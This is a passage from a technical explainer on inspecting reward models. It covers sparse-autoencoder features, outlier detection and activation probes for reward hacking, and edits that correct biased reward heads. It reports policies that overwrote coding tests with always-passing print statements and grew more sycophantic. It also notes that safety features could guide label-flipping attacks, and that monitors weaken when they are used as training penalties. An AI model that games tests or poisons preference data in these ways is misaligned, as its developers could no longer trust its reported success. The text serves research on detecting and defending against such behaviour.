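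The patched activations should also stay within the range that ordinary texts produce. Nadaf's library can flag those that don't by measuring their distance from the average, relative to how much each direction normally varies. Its default threshold is 2, but in 4,096 dimensions ordinary activations would typically lie about 64 units from the average (the square root of 4,096). The threshold would therefore flag nearly everything unless the library rescales the distance.

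Even a well-controlled patch identifies only a component, such as an attention layer or MLP, which can respond to many properties of a text. Patching might show that the reward for triple spaces depends on a certain MLP, but not whether that MLP responds to the spacing itself or to another property that usually appears with it.

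## Breaking a reward into interpretable features

Inspectors can use a sparse autoencoder to separate the properties that a single layer responds to. It splits the layer's output into features that they can name and remove one at a time. In a reward model, the autoencoder also turns the score into a sum with one term for each feature.

### From activations to a sum

The autoencoder's decoder rebuilds the hidden state h as

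h ≈ Σ z_i d_i + c

where z_i is the activation of feature i, d_i is the direction the decoder has learned for it, and c is a constant vector. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, put this expression into the formula for the reward head. With e for the part of h that the dictionary misses, the reward becomes

r = Σ z_i (w · d_i) + w · e + constant

The factor w · d_i is the same for every text. If it is positive, the feature raises the reward whenever it is active.

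This example uses the two pesticide answers again, with invented numbers. In the informative answer, a feature for symptoms has activation 4 and factor 0.2, so it adds 0.8 to the reward, and a feature for quantities adds 0.3. In the other answer, a feature for reassurance adds 0.3. The features account for 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.8 of the 1.0-point gap, and the remaining 0.2 comes from e.

A dictionary can rebuild h well and still get the reward wrong, if its small errors lie along w. Beigi and colleagues therefore add a second term to the training loss:

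‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (w · h − w · ĥ)²

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector. They applied this to a reward function that they had reconstructed from a policy's behaviour, so their features describe the reconstruction and not the original reward model.

The sum works only at the last layer, for the vector that the reward head reads. At earlier layers, w · d_i captures only a feature's direct effect, so inspectors estimate the total effect with a gradient:

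change in r when feature i is removed ≈ −z_i (∇r · d_i)

At the last layer, ∇r equals w, and the formula is exact. At earlier layers it's an estimate, which the inspector can check by removing the feature and running the rest of the network.

Researchers also train dictionaries on classifiers. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that shows which of the texts activating a feature are misclassified. *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses features from Qwen3Guard to flag unsafe text while the policy is still generating it.

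The list of active features also has to be short enough to read. In *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025), a dictionary for one layer of a process reward model still averaged about 3,600 active features after training, whereas 20 to 100 is more common.

### The first dictionaries for a preference model

Riggs and Brinkmann published the first detailed study of this kind in 2024. They studied an open preference model with about 7 billion parameters, built on the language model GPT-J and trained on Anthropic's preference data. They trained six dictionaries of about 32,000 features each, one each for layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20. They looked for the features that mattered most in the 2,000 pairs with the largest gap between the preferred and the rejected answer.

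Removing 32,000 features one by one would have taken too long, so they first estimated every feature's effect with attribution patching, which is the gradient formula above averaged over four steps, as in integrated gradients. They then removed each of the top 300 features in turn to measure its actual effect. This took about a hundredth of the computation that removing all 32,000 would have taken.

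One feature responded to "I don't know". Removing it raised the reward of one preferred answer from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the rejected answer's reward unchanged, because the feature wasn't active there. That is a large effect, since preferred and rejected answers in the whole dataset differ by only about 1 point on average. Riggs then wrote new answers to test the feature. When the question was the capital of France, "I don't know" scored −7.19, lower than a "yo mama" joke. Removing the feature closed only part of the gap. Some of the rest came from punctuation, which the model also rewarded.

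The other features gave similar results:

- **Web addresses.** Invented addresses scored lower than an unrelated fact about Paris. Separate features responded to "https", to slashes and to endings such as ".com". Removing the top five together didn't close the gap.
- **Conceding to the user.** Adding a statement that the user was right and the assistant wrong raised the reward a lot, on questions about geography, literature, whales and planets. Removing three features lowered the reward again, but not all the way.
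- **Thanks.** Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its reward. Removing four features undid the whole increase in only some of the tests.
- **Repetition.** Removing two features helped answers that repeated themselves word for word, helped paraphrased repetition slightly, and had no effect on ordinary answers.

Features for film titles and famous names also seemed to affect the reward, but Riggs could not write answers that exploited them.

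A dictionary spreads one concept over many entries, which may be one reason the features never explain a whole difference. Beigi and colleagues found 22 features connected with a preference for length, of which 8 responded to wordy elaboration, 6 to restatement, 5 to needless caveats and 3 to padded lists. An inspector who removes only the top three or five features leaves the others in place. The dictionaries also got worse in later layers, which is awkward because the exact sum is available only at the end of the network. The dictionary for layer 20 left a large share of the activations unexplained.

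### Whether reading the answers would find the same biases

A reader asked whether breaking a reward into features works better than looking at high-scoring answers, and pointed out that staff at AI companies already look at those answers. The staff notice that many of them are long or say "thank you", and edit an answer to check whether its score changes.

Riggs replied that features suggest hypotheses and isolate effects. Someone who shortens an answer to test for length bias may also delete its final full stop, which changes the reward for a reason other than length. A list of the features that changed would reveal this. But Riggs did not run the comparison, and had low expectations that the current version would find unknown biases across a large dataset. The reply supports using features to check counterfactual rewrites more strongly than it supports using them to discover biases.

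Another commenter counted strings in the training data. The text "https://" appeared only in the rejected answer in 940 pairs and only in the preferred answer in 199. A rule against web addresses would therefore have picked the preferred answer in 83% of these pairs, which is probably why the preference model learned one. The counts for "I don't know" were 230 and 165, so a similar rule would have been right only 58% of the time.

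A simple search was enough to confirm the bias against web addresses. The commenter knew what to search for from the features, but might also have learned it by reading the lowest-scoring answers.

The features are also rather crude, and a third commenter wondered whether dictionaries can only find crude ones. Riggs thought the crudeness came from the preference model, which was small and poor at separating good answers from bad ones.

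### SAFER

If features show what a comparison teaches, they can help choose training data. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, tested this on two reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, trained on about 102,000 comparisons about safety. They trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on activations three-quarters of the way through each network, and scored every feature by

s_i = (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻) / (h_i⁺ + h_i⁻ + C)

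Here h_i⁺ is the feature's total activation on preferred answers, h_i⁻ is its total on rejected ones, and C is a constant that keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the top features' relevance to safety from 1 to 5, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 that got a 5.

They then scored each comparison by how much more the preferred answer activated the safe features per token, and how much less it activated the unsafe ones, than the rejected answer did. They corrupted the data by flipping the labels of the highest-scoring comparisons, then trained a new reward model on it. The table gives the smaller model's results on RewardBench, where the original scored 92.3 on safety and 89.4 on chat.

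| How they chose the comparisons to flip | Safety, 0.5% flipped | Safety, 5% flipped | Chat, 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the gap in reward | 89.9 | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By safety features | 83.1 | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Flipping about 500 comparisons chosen using the features lowered the safety score by 9 points. Choosing them by reward gap instead lowered the safety score less and the chat score much more, so the features identify comparisons that matter specifically for safety. An attacker could also use the features to choose which comparisons to flip to make a model less safe.

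Cleaning the data worked less well. Removing the 4% of comparisons with the lowest scores raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 on the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 on the larger one. RewardBench has 740 safety pairs, so each gain amounts to about a dozen pairs. Shi and colleagues picked 4% as the best of five settings using these same test scores. Their baselines selected comparisons at random or by reward gap. They reported no baseline that used a classifier to look for the wording of refusals, which might find many of the same comparisons.

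### Building the dictionary into the reward model

An ordinary dictionary leaves part of the reward unexplained. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid this with a design called SARM, in which the reward head reads the features directly. They train a dictionary halfway through a Llama 3 model, using the last token of each sentence, because they want features that describe a passage and not single words. They then discard the decoder and all the later layers, freeze the encoder, and train the remaining layers and a new linear head on human comparisons. The reward is

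r = Σ z_i w_i

with no error term. An inspector can list the active features and their weights, and the list adds up to the score.

A SARM with 4.3 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model. Replacing the encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size reduced the score to 68.4, so the dictionary's training helped. Zhang and colleagues did not report a score for the same shortened network with an ordinary head, which would show whether reading the reward from features lowers accuracy.

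The design also allows direct edits. One edit scaled the weight of the feature most associated with safe answers in a separate dataset. Rewards for good answers to safety questions rose, while other rewards hardly changed. The rise follows from the arithmetic if the feature is active on those answers. The lack of change elsewhere is more informative because it shows that the feature is specific.

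In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) use a dictionary to train reward models with less data and fewer trainable parameters. They leave the language model unchanged and take a public dictionary for one of its layers. From it they pick the 128 features that are active more often on good answers than on bad ones, and the 128 that are active more often on bad answers. They measure how far the hidden state points along each feature's direction and feed these 256 numbers to a small network, which produces the score. About 1,000 comparisons are enough to train it, with under 1% of the usual number of trainable parameters.

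The control experiments, run on Gemma 2 9B, are the most useful part for someone inspecting a reward model. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| 256 selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Feature activations | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

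Random directions did almost as well as the selected ones, losing 1.4 to 2.9 points. A few hundred measurements of nearly any kind retain most of the information, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the selected directions correspond to real concepts. The small network also has a hidden layer, so the score is no longer a sum over features.

Liu and colleagues argue that the selected directions generalize better to new text. When they used each reward model to filter training data for a policy, the policies scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher with the selected directions than with the whole hidden state. The safety scores are based on about 1,000 test items, so differences this small could be due to chance.

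### Reading the preference data itself

A dictionary can also describe the comparisons before anyone trains a reward model on them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, turn each answer into an embedding, a vector that summarises its content, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A dictionary of only 32 features, with about four active per pair, then describes how the two answers differ. GPT-5 names each feature after comparing five pairs that activate it strongly. A second model applies the name to 300 new pairs, and the team discards the feature if the model's judgements don't correlate with its activations. The last step is a regression for each feature:

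P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α + β z + γ · difference in length)

where β measures how strongly the feature predicts people's choices between answers of the same length.

Across seven datasets, the features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a reward model trained on the same data. The features therefore achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. In one dataset where annotators had explained their choices in writing, at least one of the four active features matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four random inactive features.

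The datasets contradict one another. Jokes raise an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and lower it in Anthropic's data. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote on chatbots' answers, a refusal lowers the chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and many of the winning answers comply with harmful requests. In Anthropic's data, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowers the chance of winning by 14 points. Riggs and Brinkmann's preference model learned from that dataset, so its penalty for "I don't know" may reflect the annotators' general tendency to reject such answers, even though the phrase is only slightly more common in rejected answers.

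These are correlations, and a feature's name can mislead. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning sustainability lowers a response's chance of winning by 34 points. Most of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left, and the examples suggest that they objected to sustainability being irrelevant to the question rather than to the topic itself. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic everywhere, even where it is relevant.

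To test whether the features are useful, Movva and colleagues flipped the labels of the 1,000 LMArena comparisons in which the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original data got 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety questions right, below the 25% expected by chance. A model trained after the flips got 46.2%, and its other scores were about the same as the first model's.

The work of Movva and colleagues also bears on the question Riggs left open. Inverse Constitutional AI, which prompts a language model to propose principles behind people's choices, missed the preference against refusals on LMArena and found fewer significant preferences overall. But they note that another method, based on prompting and clustering, did find that many LMArena votes conflict with safety. Apparently this bias can also be found by reading the examples, depending on how it is done.

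### Testing the labels

The names that language models give to features depend on which texts the researchers used. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues used film reviews in an earlier experiment on small language models trained with reinforcement learning. GPT-4 described 13 of 50 features in the model before that training as concerned with opinions in film reviews, but the team doubted that so many really were. If every text were a film review, a feature for negative opinions in general would look like a feature for negative opinions in film reviews.

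Published labels often look doubtful on a closer reading. Shi and colleagues' top feature scores +0.59, which by their formula means it is more active on the preferred, safer answers, but GPT-4o described it as content that promotes harm. The feature may respond to any mention of harm, including in refusals that name what they refuse. One of SARM's features is labeled "Ethical considerations", but the sentences that activate it include an offer to answer further questions.

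A label based on the texts that activate a feature is also weak evidence of what the feature does. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) described features of a language model twice, once from the texts that activate them and once from how altering them changes the output. The two descriptions had different meanings for 70.7% of the features where both were reliable. In a reward model, the sign of w · d_i at least shows whether a last-layer feature raises or lowers the score.

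Choosing features because they separate good answers from bad ones creates a further problem, which Nagilla, Manta and colleagues studied in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (August 2026). They collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning runs and trained a dictionary on the activations these texts produced in Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model. They measured how well the features separated the two groups using the silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they are far apart. The score was 0.005 with all 16,384 features and 0.79 with only the features they had selected because they differed between the groups.

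The selected features may only track whether the solution was finished, not whether the reasoning was good. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones. Without using any activations, three cues (length, a boxed answer and a properly closed reasoning section) separated the groups with an AUC of 0.70. A public dictionary trained on ordinary text didn't separate them at all, so the 0.79 seems to come from fitting and selecting features on the same 2,000 solutions.

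Completeness may not be the whole explanation either. A classifier using only the words and phrases in each solution reached an AUC of 0.84, and 0.83 after the team removed the format cues. The groups must therefore differ in other vocabulary, which could reflect the topic, the style or the quality of the reasoning. The 0.70 figure is also uncertain, with a reported spread of ±0.20.

The same doubt applies to methods that choose a reward model's features by contrasting two sets of examples. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) used GPT-4o to reword pairs of answers until a reward model reversed its preference, then trained classifiers to tell the reworded pairs from the originals. For a Skywork model on Anthropic's data, a classifier trained on dictionary features was right 94.6% of the time, while one trained on raw activations was right 50.9%. The dictionary features made some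 difference between the pairs easier to learn, but that difference may have been GPT-4o's phrasing, which was in every reworded pair and none of the originals. Reworded pairs that left the preference unchanged would make a better comparison group.

Before naming a feature after a quality such as sound reasoning, an inspector can train a simple text classifier on the same two groups to see how well surface cues alone separate them. A stricter test uses pairs of finished solutions that match in length and format, where only one has an error in its working. A feature that tracks the reasoning will activate differently on the two solutions, and removing it should shrink the gap between their rewards.

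## Recognising reward hacking from a reward model's activations

The reward can't show when a policy starts to exploit its reward model, because it keeps rising either way. Gao and colleagues could see quality fall only because they had a second, "gold" model, which a real training run lacks. The reward model's activations may offer a substitute. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model called InfoRM, whose activations for hacked answers lie far from its activations for answers the policy wrote before reinforcement learning.

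### A reward model with a bottleneck

An ordinary reward model passes its last hidden state, with thousands of entries, straight to the reward head. InfoRM first compresses it into a vector s of 128 or 256 entries. For each entry, a linear layer computes a mean μ and a spread σ from the text x, and the model adds random noise ε:

s = μ(x) + σ(x) · ε

A small network then turns s into the reward. In theory, training maximises

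I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. X is the text, Y is the annotator's choice and S is the compressed vector. The first term favours information that predicts the choice, and the second penalises anything else that S retains about the text. Both are hard to compute, so Miao and colleagues maximise a lower bound instead. For each comparison it is

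log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − β · [KL(chosen) + KL(rejected)]

The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry objective. Each KL term measures how far the distribution of s for that text is from standard normal noise, and a single entry of s contributes ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). An entry with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has no penalty but carries no information about the text. An entry with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 has a penalty of 2.3, or 0.23 after multiplying by β = 0.1, the value that worked best. Training will keep such an entry only if it improves the prediction of annotators' choices enough to outweigh the penalty.

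The bottleneck therefore discards information that doesn't help predict choices, but it can keep a shortcut that does, such as answer length. Policies trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than policies trained with an ordinary reward model, though the objective doesn't guarantee this.

### Measuring how unusual an answer is

To build a baseline, Miao and colleagues run InfoRM on answers that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning, and compute the mean m and covariance matrix Σ of the compressed vectors. The Mahalanobis distance of a new answer from this baseline is

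D = √((s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m))

It measures distance relative to how much the baseline answers vary in each direction. Suppose s has two uncorrelated entries with mean zero and variances of 4 and 0.25, so their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. Then

- the point (2, 2) has D = √(2²/4 + 2²/0.25) = √17, or about 4.1
- the point (4, 0) has D = √(4²/4 + 0²/0.25) = 2

In ordinary distance, (4, 0) is farther from the mean than (2, 2) is, at 4 compared with 2.8. But (4, 0) is only two standard deviations from the mean along the first entry, while (2, 2) is four standard deviations from it along the second.

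If the baseline vectors follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, so each answer's D² can be converted to a p-value. In the example, 0.02% of baseline answers would lie farther out than (2, 2), and 13.5% farther out than (4, 0). Miao and colleagues flag answers with a p-value below 1% and track the share of flagged answers during training. With vectors of 128 entries, a typical baseline answer would lie about 11 units from the mean, and the 1% cutoff would be about 13 units.

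The test should flag about 1% of answers from an unchanged policy, but two adjustments make this figure unreliable. The team drops extreme answers from the baseline, which shrinks Σ and so increases the distances of other answers. It also applies a mapping that makes hacked answers stand out more. Anyone using the test should measure its false-alarm rate on fresh answers from the starting policy.

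Miao and colleagues tested the method on four base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5). They instructed GPT-4 to label an answer as hacked if it badly repeated itself, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. On all four models and 15 datasets, the hacked answers lay well outside the baseline cluster, while the trained policy's other answers stayed close to it. Ordinary distance and cosine distance did not separate the groups clearly in the one setting where the team compared them. When a policy was trained against an ordinary reward model, the share of its answers that the method flagged stayed low at first and then rose sharply.

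### Using the distance during training

The distance can also serve as a penalty, so that the policy maximises r − γD. The best value of γ was 0.1. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged a Llama 2 policy trained with InfoRM and this penalty to be better or worse than policies trained in other ways. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Opponent's training | Helpfulness, wins / losses (%) | Harmlessness, wins / losses (%) |
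|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 59.8 / 10.9 | 65.8 / 6.4 |
| Ordinary reward model, KL penalty | 66.3 / 9.6 | 42.8 / 16.1 |
| InfoRM, no penalty | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 |
| InfoRM, KL penalty | 57.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 24.2 |

On helpfulness, the distance penalty added little to InfoRM, so most of the gain over the ordinary reward model came from the bottleneck. The penalty helped more on harmlessness, where InfoRM alone still allowed some hacking. GPT-4 labelled the hacks and also judged these comparisons, so any kind of hack it overlooks would be missing from both sets of results.

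Penalising the distance also makes it less useful as a detector. The policy learns to stay near the baseline whether or not it has stopped hacking, so a low flagged share becomes weak evidence that hacking has stopped. Using the distance only to decide when to stop training avoids this problem. On Llama 2, stopping when the flagged share rose improved the results of training against an ordinary reward model, and gave better results than a KL penalty. InfoRM can therefore monitor a policy that trains against a different reward model.

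### When unusual doesn't mean hacked

A p-value measures how unusual an answer is compared with the baseline answers, not how bad it is. Reinforcement learning is supposed to produce answers that the starting policy seldom wrote, so a much better answer could also be an outlier. As an invented example, suppose 500 of 10,000 answers are hacked, and the test flags 90% of the hacked answers and 5% of the good ones. It would flag 450 hacked answers and 475 good ones. A sudden rise in the share of flagged answers would still be a useful warning, but penalising each flagged answer would discourage many good ones.

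A hack may also look like an ordinary answer. GPT-4's three criteria describe obvious failures and don't cover flattery or invented sources. The hacked answers in RewardHackBench would be a harder test, because many of them match the correct answer in length and structure.

Comparison with a baseline also misses faults that the policy already had. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a Llama 2 policy's sycophancy rate rose from 36% before reinforcement learning to 72% after it. If a third of the baseline answers are already sycophantic, another one will hardly stand out, even though the rate has doubled.

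In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report a case where distance from the reward models' training data was a misleading sign of hacking. They prepared three versions of a policy with increasingly strict limits on how far it could move from its starting point, then trained each one against a group of small reward models. The strictest version wrote the answers closest to the reward models' training data but had the highest hacking score (146, against 43 and 31).

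This is weak evidence. Three versions would fall into a given order by chance one time in six. The gap between proxy and true reward was also negative for most of training, which by the team's definition means the true reward was doing better than the proxy. The team measured cosine distance in ordinary reward models, so the result doesn't directly test InfoRM.

### Reward models without the bottleneck

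Miao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in an ordinary reward model and didn't find it. The answers were more scattered, and some outliers weren't cases of reward hacking. They conclude that their test applies only to InfoRM.

An ordinary reward model may still contain the information in a form that simple distance doesn't reveal. *Adversarial Reward Auditing* extracts it by training a classifier, the auditor, on the reward model's last hidden state. A second model, the hacker, learns to write answers that score highly and that the auditor classifies as genuine. The auditor in turn learns to tell the hacker's exploits from answers that people preferred. An answer is used as a training example of an exploit if it scores higher than the preferred answer and its hidden state differs from the rejected answer's in an unusual direction.

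Beigi and colleagues tested the auditor on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high rewards. The average reward was 0.91 for the genuine answers and 0.89 for the exploits, so the reward was almost useless for telling them apart. The auditor's estimated probability that an answer was genuine averaged 0.89 for the genuine answers and 0.21 for the exploits. GPT-4, which was given only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34.

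Across sycophancy, length bias and cheating on coding tests, the auditor's average AUC was 0.82. An auditor trained on either sycophancy or length bias worked fairly well on the other (0.75 to 0.77), but transfer to or from coding was close to chance (0.55 to 0.62). The reported error rates for genuine answers and exploits were both below 9%, which would imply an AUC of at least 0.85, so the two results must come from different test sets.

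*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) estimates the uncertainty of an ordinary reward model's rewards from its last-layer embeddings alone. This estimate can miss reward hacking, because a reward model can assign a wrong reward with low uncertainty when a response uses a shortcut that was common in its training data.

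### Signs inside the policy

The policy's own activations can reveal hacking when there is no reward model, for example when a program tests the policy's code. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on programming problems, with a reward of 0.5 for code that compiles and 3 more for passing every test. They allowed the policies to overwrite the tests.

For about ten steps, both policies often rewrote the tests but failed, because their own code couldn't pass the new ones. They then tried to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25, they replaced the tests with print statements that always pass, and this soon became their main strategy.

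Wu and Tang tracked three directions in the policies' activations, for taking shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated. They computed each by averaging the difference in hidden states across 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to coding. In one pair about shortcuts, one speaker closes support tickets without fixing anything because the metric counts closures, and the other fixes the problem.

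The shortcut score rose with the rate of hacking in both models, and stayed flat when the policies couldn't change the tests. It separated hacked answers from others with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for verbosity, formality and code style. The deception score rose only slightly, and the evaluation-awareness score rose moderately in Phi but hardly at all in Llama. Wu and Tang suggest that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunism rather than deliberate deceit. But the shortcut direction had an advantage over the other two, because its sentences describe gaming a metric, which is what the policies were doing.

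They then used the shortcut score to change the reward. For each answer with an above-average score, they replaced the reward r with

r · (1 − α · sigmoid(z))

where z is the answer's shortcut score, standardised within its group. They describe this as a discount, but with α = 2 it turns a positive reward negative, because sigmoid(z) is above ½ whenever z is positive. At z = 1, a successful hack's reward of 3.5 becomes −1.6. This may explain why Phi still hacked 84% of the time with α = 1, which keeps the reward positive, but only 24.9% of the time with α = 2.

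| Method | Hack rate, Phi (%) | Hack rate, Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9 | 78.9 |
| Removing the shortcut direction as the policy writes | 72.3 | 53.4 |
| Penalty from a language model that reads the answer | 31.6 | 23.6 |
| Penalty from the shortcut score, α = 2 | 24.9 | 15.1 |

The shortcut penalty reduced hacking substantially, but a language model reading the answers achieved most of that reduction without using activations. Wu and Tang write that the score comes from the last token of the prompt, but that would give every answer to the same prompt an identical score and a penalty of zero. They presumably used a later token.

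Such a penalty can weaken the monitor, as with InfoRM's distance. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that penalising an internal representation suppressed hacking but could make the original monitor less reliable. A newly fitted probe still scored 0.97 to 0.98 at detecting hacks at every checkpoint, so monitors probably need regular retraining on labelled examples.

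Other signs of reward hacking can be detected without concept directions. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) reports that energy loss, a measure based on the size of the hidden states in the policy's final layer, rises during reinforcement learning, and most for hacked answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes this measure as well suited to continuous monitoring because it needs no extra network. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) also reports that the policy's hidden states differ between over-optimised and normal answers.

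### Which signal comes first

InfoRM reads finished answers, so it can't detect hacking until the policy has written some hacked answers. The policy's activations might change earlier. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against incomplete tests with three loopholes, and looked for three abilities that might precede hacking. The table gives the training step at which each appeared.

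| Ability | In the activations | In answers to direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution is correct | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting whether the tests will accept it | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining how to exploit the tests | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking began at about step 164. An honest policy would also learn to judge correctness, so the first warning specific to hacking is probably the one at step 96. The activations gave a warning only 4 to 7 steps earlier than the direct questions did. The team also computed the directions from a checkpoint at step 200, after hacking had begun, so using them at step 96 would have required directions from an earlier run. Removing the directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points but also increased ordinary failures.

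The policy's abilities can persist after its answers look normal again. When the team switched to complete tests at step 180, hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the policy's answers to direct questions still showed all three abilities about as often as before. A detector that used only the policy's ordinary answers would probably have found little wrong during this period. After the team restored the loopholes, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps.

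Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) found in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* that signs of reward hacking were strongest early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's. They had fine-tuned these models on examples of hacking, so the results don't show when hacking would emerge during reinforcement learning.

None of these studies tracked reward model outliers and policy activations in the same training run, so which signal appears first is untested. Predictions from behaviour may come earlier than both. Before reinforcement learning starts, *SimHack* (2026) simulates a policy's behaviour to predict when hacking will begin, with a median error of 11.3%. The starting policy's hacking rate alone can't predict this, because the onset also depends on the training settings and on chance.

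## Correcting a biased reward model

Once tests have confirmed a bias, developers can retrain the reward model on corrected pairs, edit its reward head, or override some of its neurons while it scores answers. Retraining can change anything in the network, but each bias needs new data, such as the targeted pairs that He and colleagues built. Editing the reward head takes a few dozen examples and no training, but it changes only the last step. Overriding neurons can change earlier layers, but it has to be done every time the model scores an answer.

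### Subtracting a direction from the reward head

HARVE, which Liu and colleagues published in June 2026 together with RewardHackBench, removes the part of the reward head that responds to known hacks:

1. Score about 20 training pairs for each hacking pattern, and pick the three or four patterns on which the reward model does worst.
2. For each of these patterns, keep only the pairs that fool the model, meaning that the hacked answer scores higher than the good one.
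3. Subtract the good answer's final hidden state from the hacked answer's, average over the fooled pairs, and scale the result to length 1. This is the pattern's hacking direction.
4. Find perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the hacking directions, and make them the columns of a matrix U. The directions overlap, so subtracting them one at a time would remove the shared part more than once.
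5. Replace the reward head w with

w_new = w − α U Uᵀ w

where U Uᵀ w is the part of w that lies in that space, and α is the strength of the edit.

Suppose hidden states have only two entries, the reward head is (3, 4), and the only hacking direction is (0, 1). A good answer at (2, 1) scores 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, and a hacked answer at (1, 3) scores 3 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 15. The part of the head along the hacking direction is (0, 4). Subtracting it leaves (3, 0), and the scores become 6 and 3. An edit with a strength of 1.25 subtracts (0, 5) instead, which leaves (3, −1). The head then penalises the hacking feature, and the scores become 5 and 0.

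Liu and colleagues chose strengths between 1.10 and 2.50, so all eight of their edited models penalise the hacking directions. Such a penalty is risky when the penalised feature is sometimes legitimate. If the second entry in the example tracks citations, an answer at (2, 3) whose citations are all real would score 3, while an equally good answer at (2, 1) would score 5.

The table gives average accuracy over the eight models. RM-Bench's hard pairs set a plainly written correct answer against a more elaborate wrong one.

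| Test | Original | Retrained | HARVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted patterns | 62.3 | 69.6 | 86.2 |
| Other patterns in RewardHackBench | 79.9 | 82.1 | 80.9 |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 56.4 | 57.0 | 61.7 |

These averages come from the paper's results for each model and amount to gains of 24.0 points on the targeted patterns and 5.3 on RM-Bench. Liu and colleagues' summary gives smaller gains of 21.1 and 2.4 points, which don't match those results. RM-Mistral gained 20.7 points on RM-Bench, while the other seven models gained about 3 on average. The team looked at RM-Bench when choosing the strength, so it isn't an independent test.

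GRM-Llama-3.2's score on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs fell from 36% to 29%, while its chat score rose from 32% to 64%. On the patterns that HARVE didn't target, three of the eight models got slightly worse, and retraining did better than HARVE on five.

The retrained models were also weak baselines. Liu and colleagues retrained on 157 benchmark pairs mixed with 785 ordinary ones, for fewer than 200 updates, and froze the reward head, so retraining could not make the change that HARVE makes. Across all of RewardHackBench's test pairs, HARVE raised FsfairX by about 7.0 points and RM-Mistral by about 9.4. Retraining by He and colleagues raised the same two models by 7.6 and 8.5 points, so HARVE's clear advantage is that it needs little compute.

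### Evidence for several hacking directions

If every hack worked through one shared feature, such as polish, removing a single direction would be enough. To test this, Liu and colleagues computed a style direction, the difference between the hidden states of the longest and shortest quarters of a set of good answers. Its average cosine with the hacking directions was 0.40. They then compared three edits by their effect on the targeted patterns:

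- removing the style direction changed accuracy by −0.8 points
- removing what remained of the hacking directions without their style part added 5.3 points
- removing the full hacking directions added 16.7 points

So style alone doesn't explain the hacks. The full edit also gained more than the other two combined, but this doesn't show that the directions interact, as Liu and colleagues infer. Accuracy changes only when a pair's ranking flips, so two changes that are each too small to flip a ranking can flip it together, even though the reward head is linear. Comparing the full edit with the removal of one averaged hacking direction would test more directly how many directions matter.

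The patterns have something in common, since editing RM-Mistral without using any answers to the wrong question still raised its accuracy on such answers from 47% to 65%.

The average cosine between the reward head and the hacking directions was −0.05 with all training pairs and 0.24 with only the fooled ones, but this evidence is also weaker than it looks. A pair counts as fooled only if its shift in hidden state has a positive component along the reward head, so the average for fooled pairs had to be positive. Some directions are based on just three fooled pairs and may partly reflect the wording of those texts.

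### Choosing edits for each dataset

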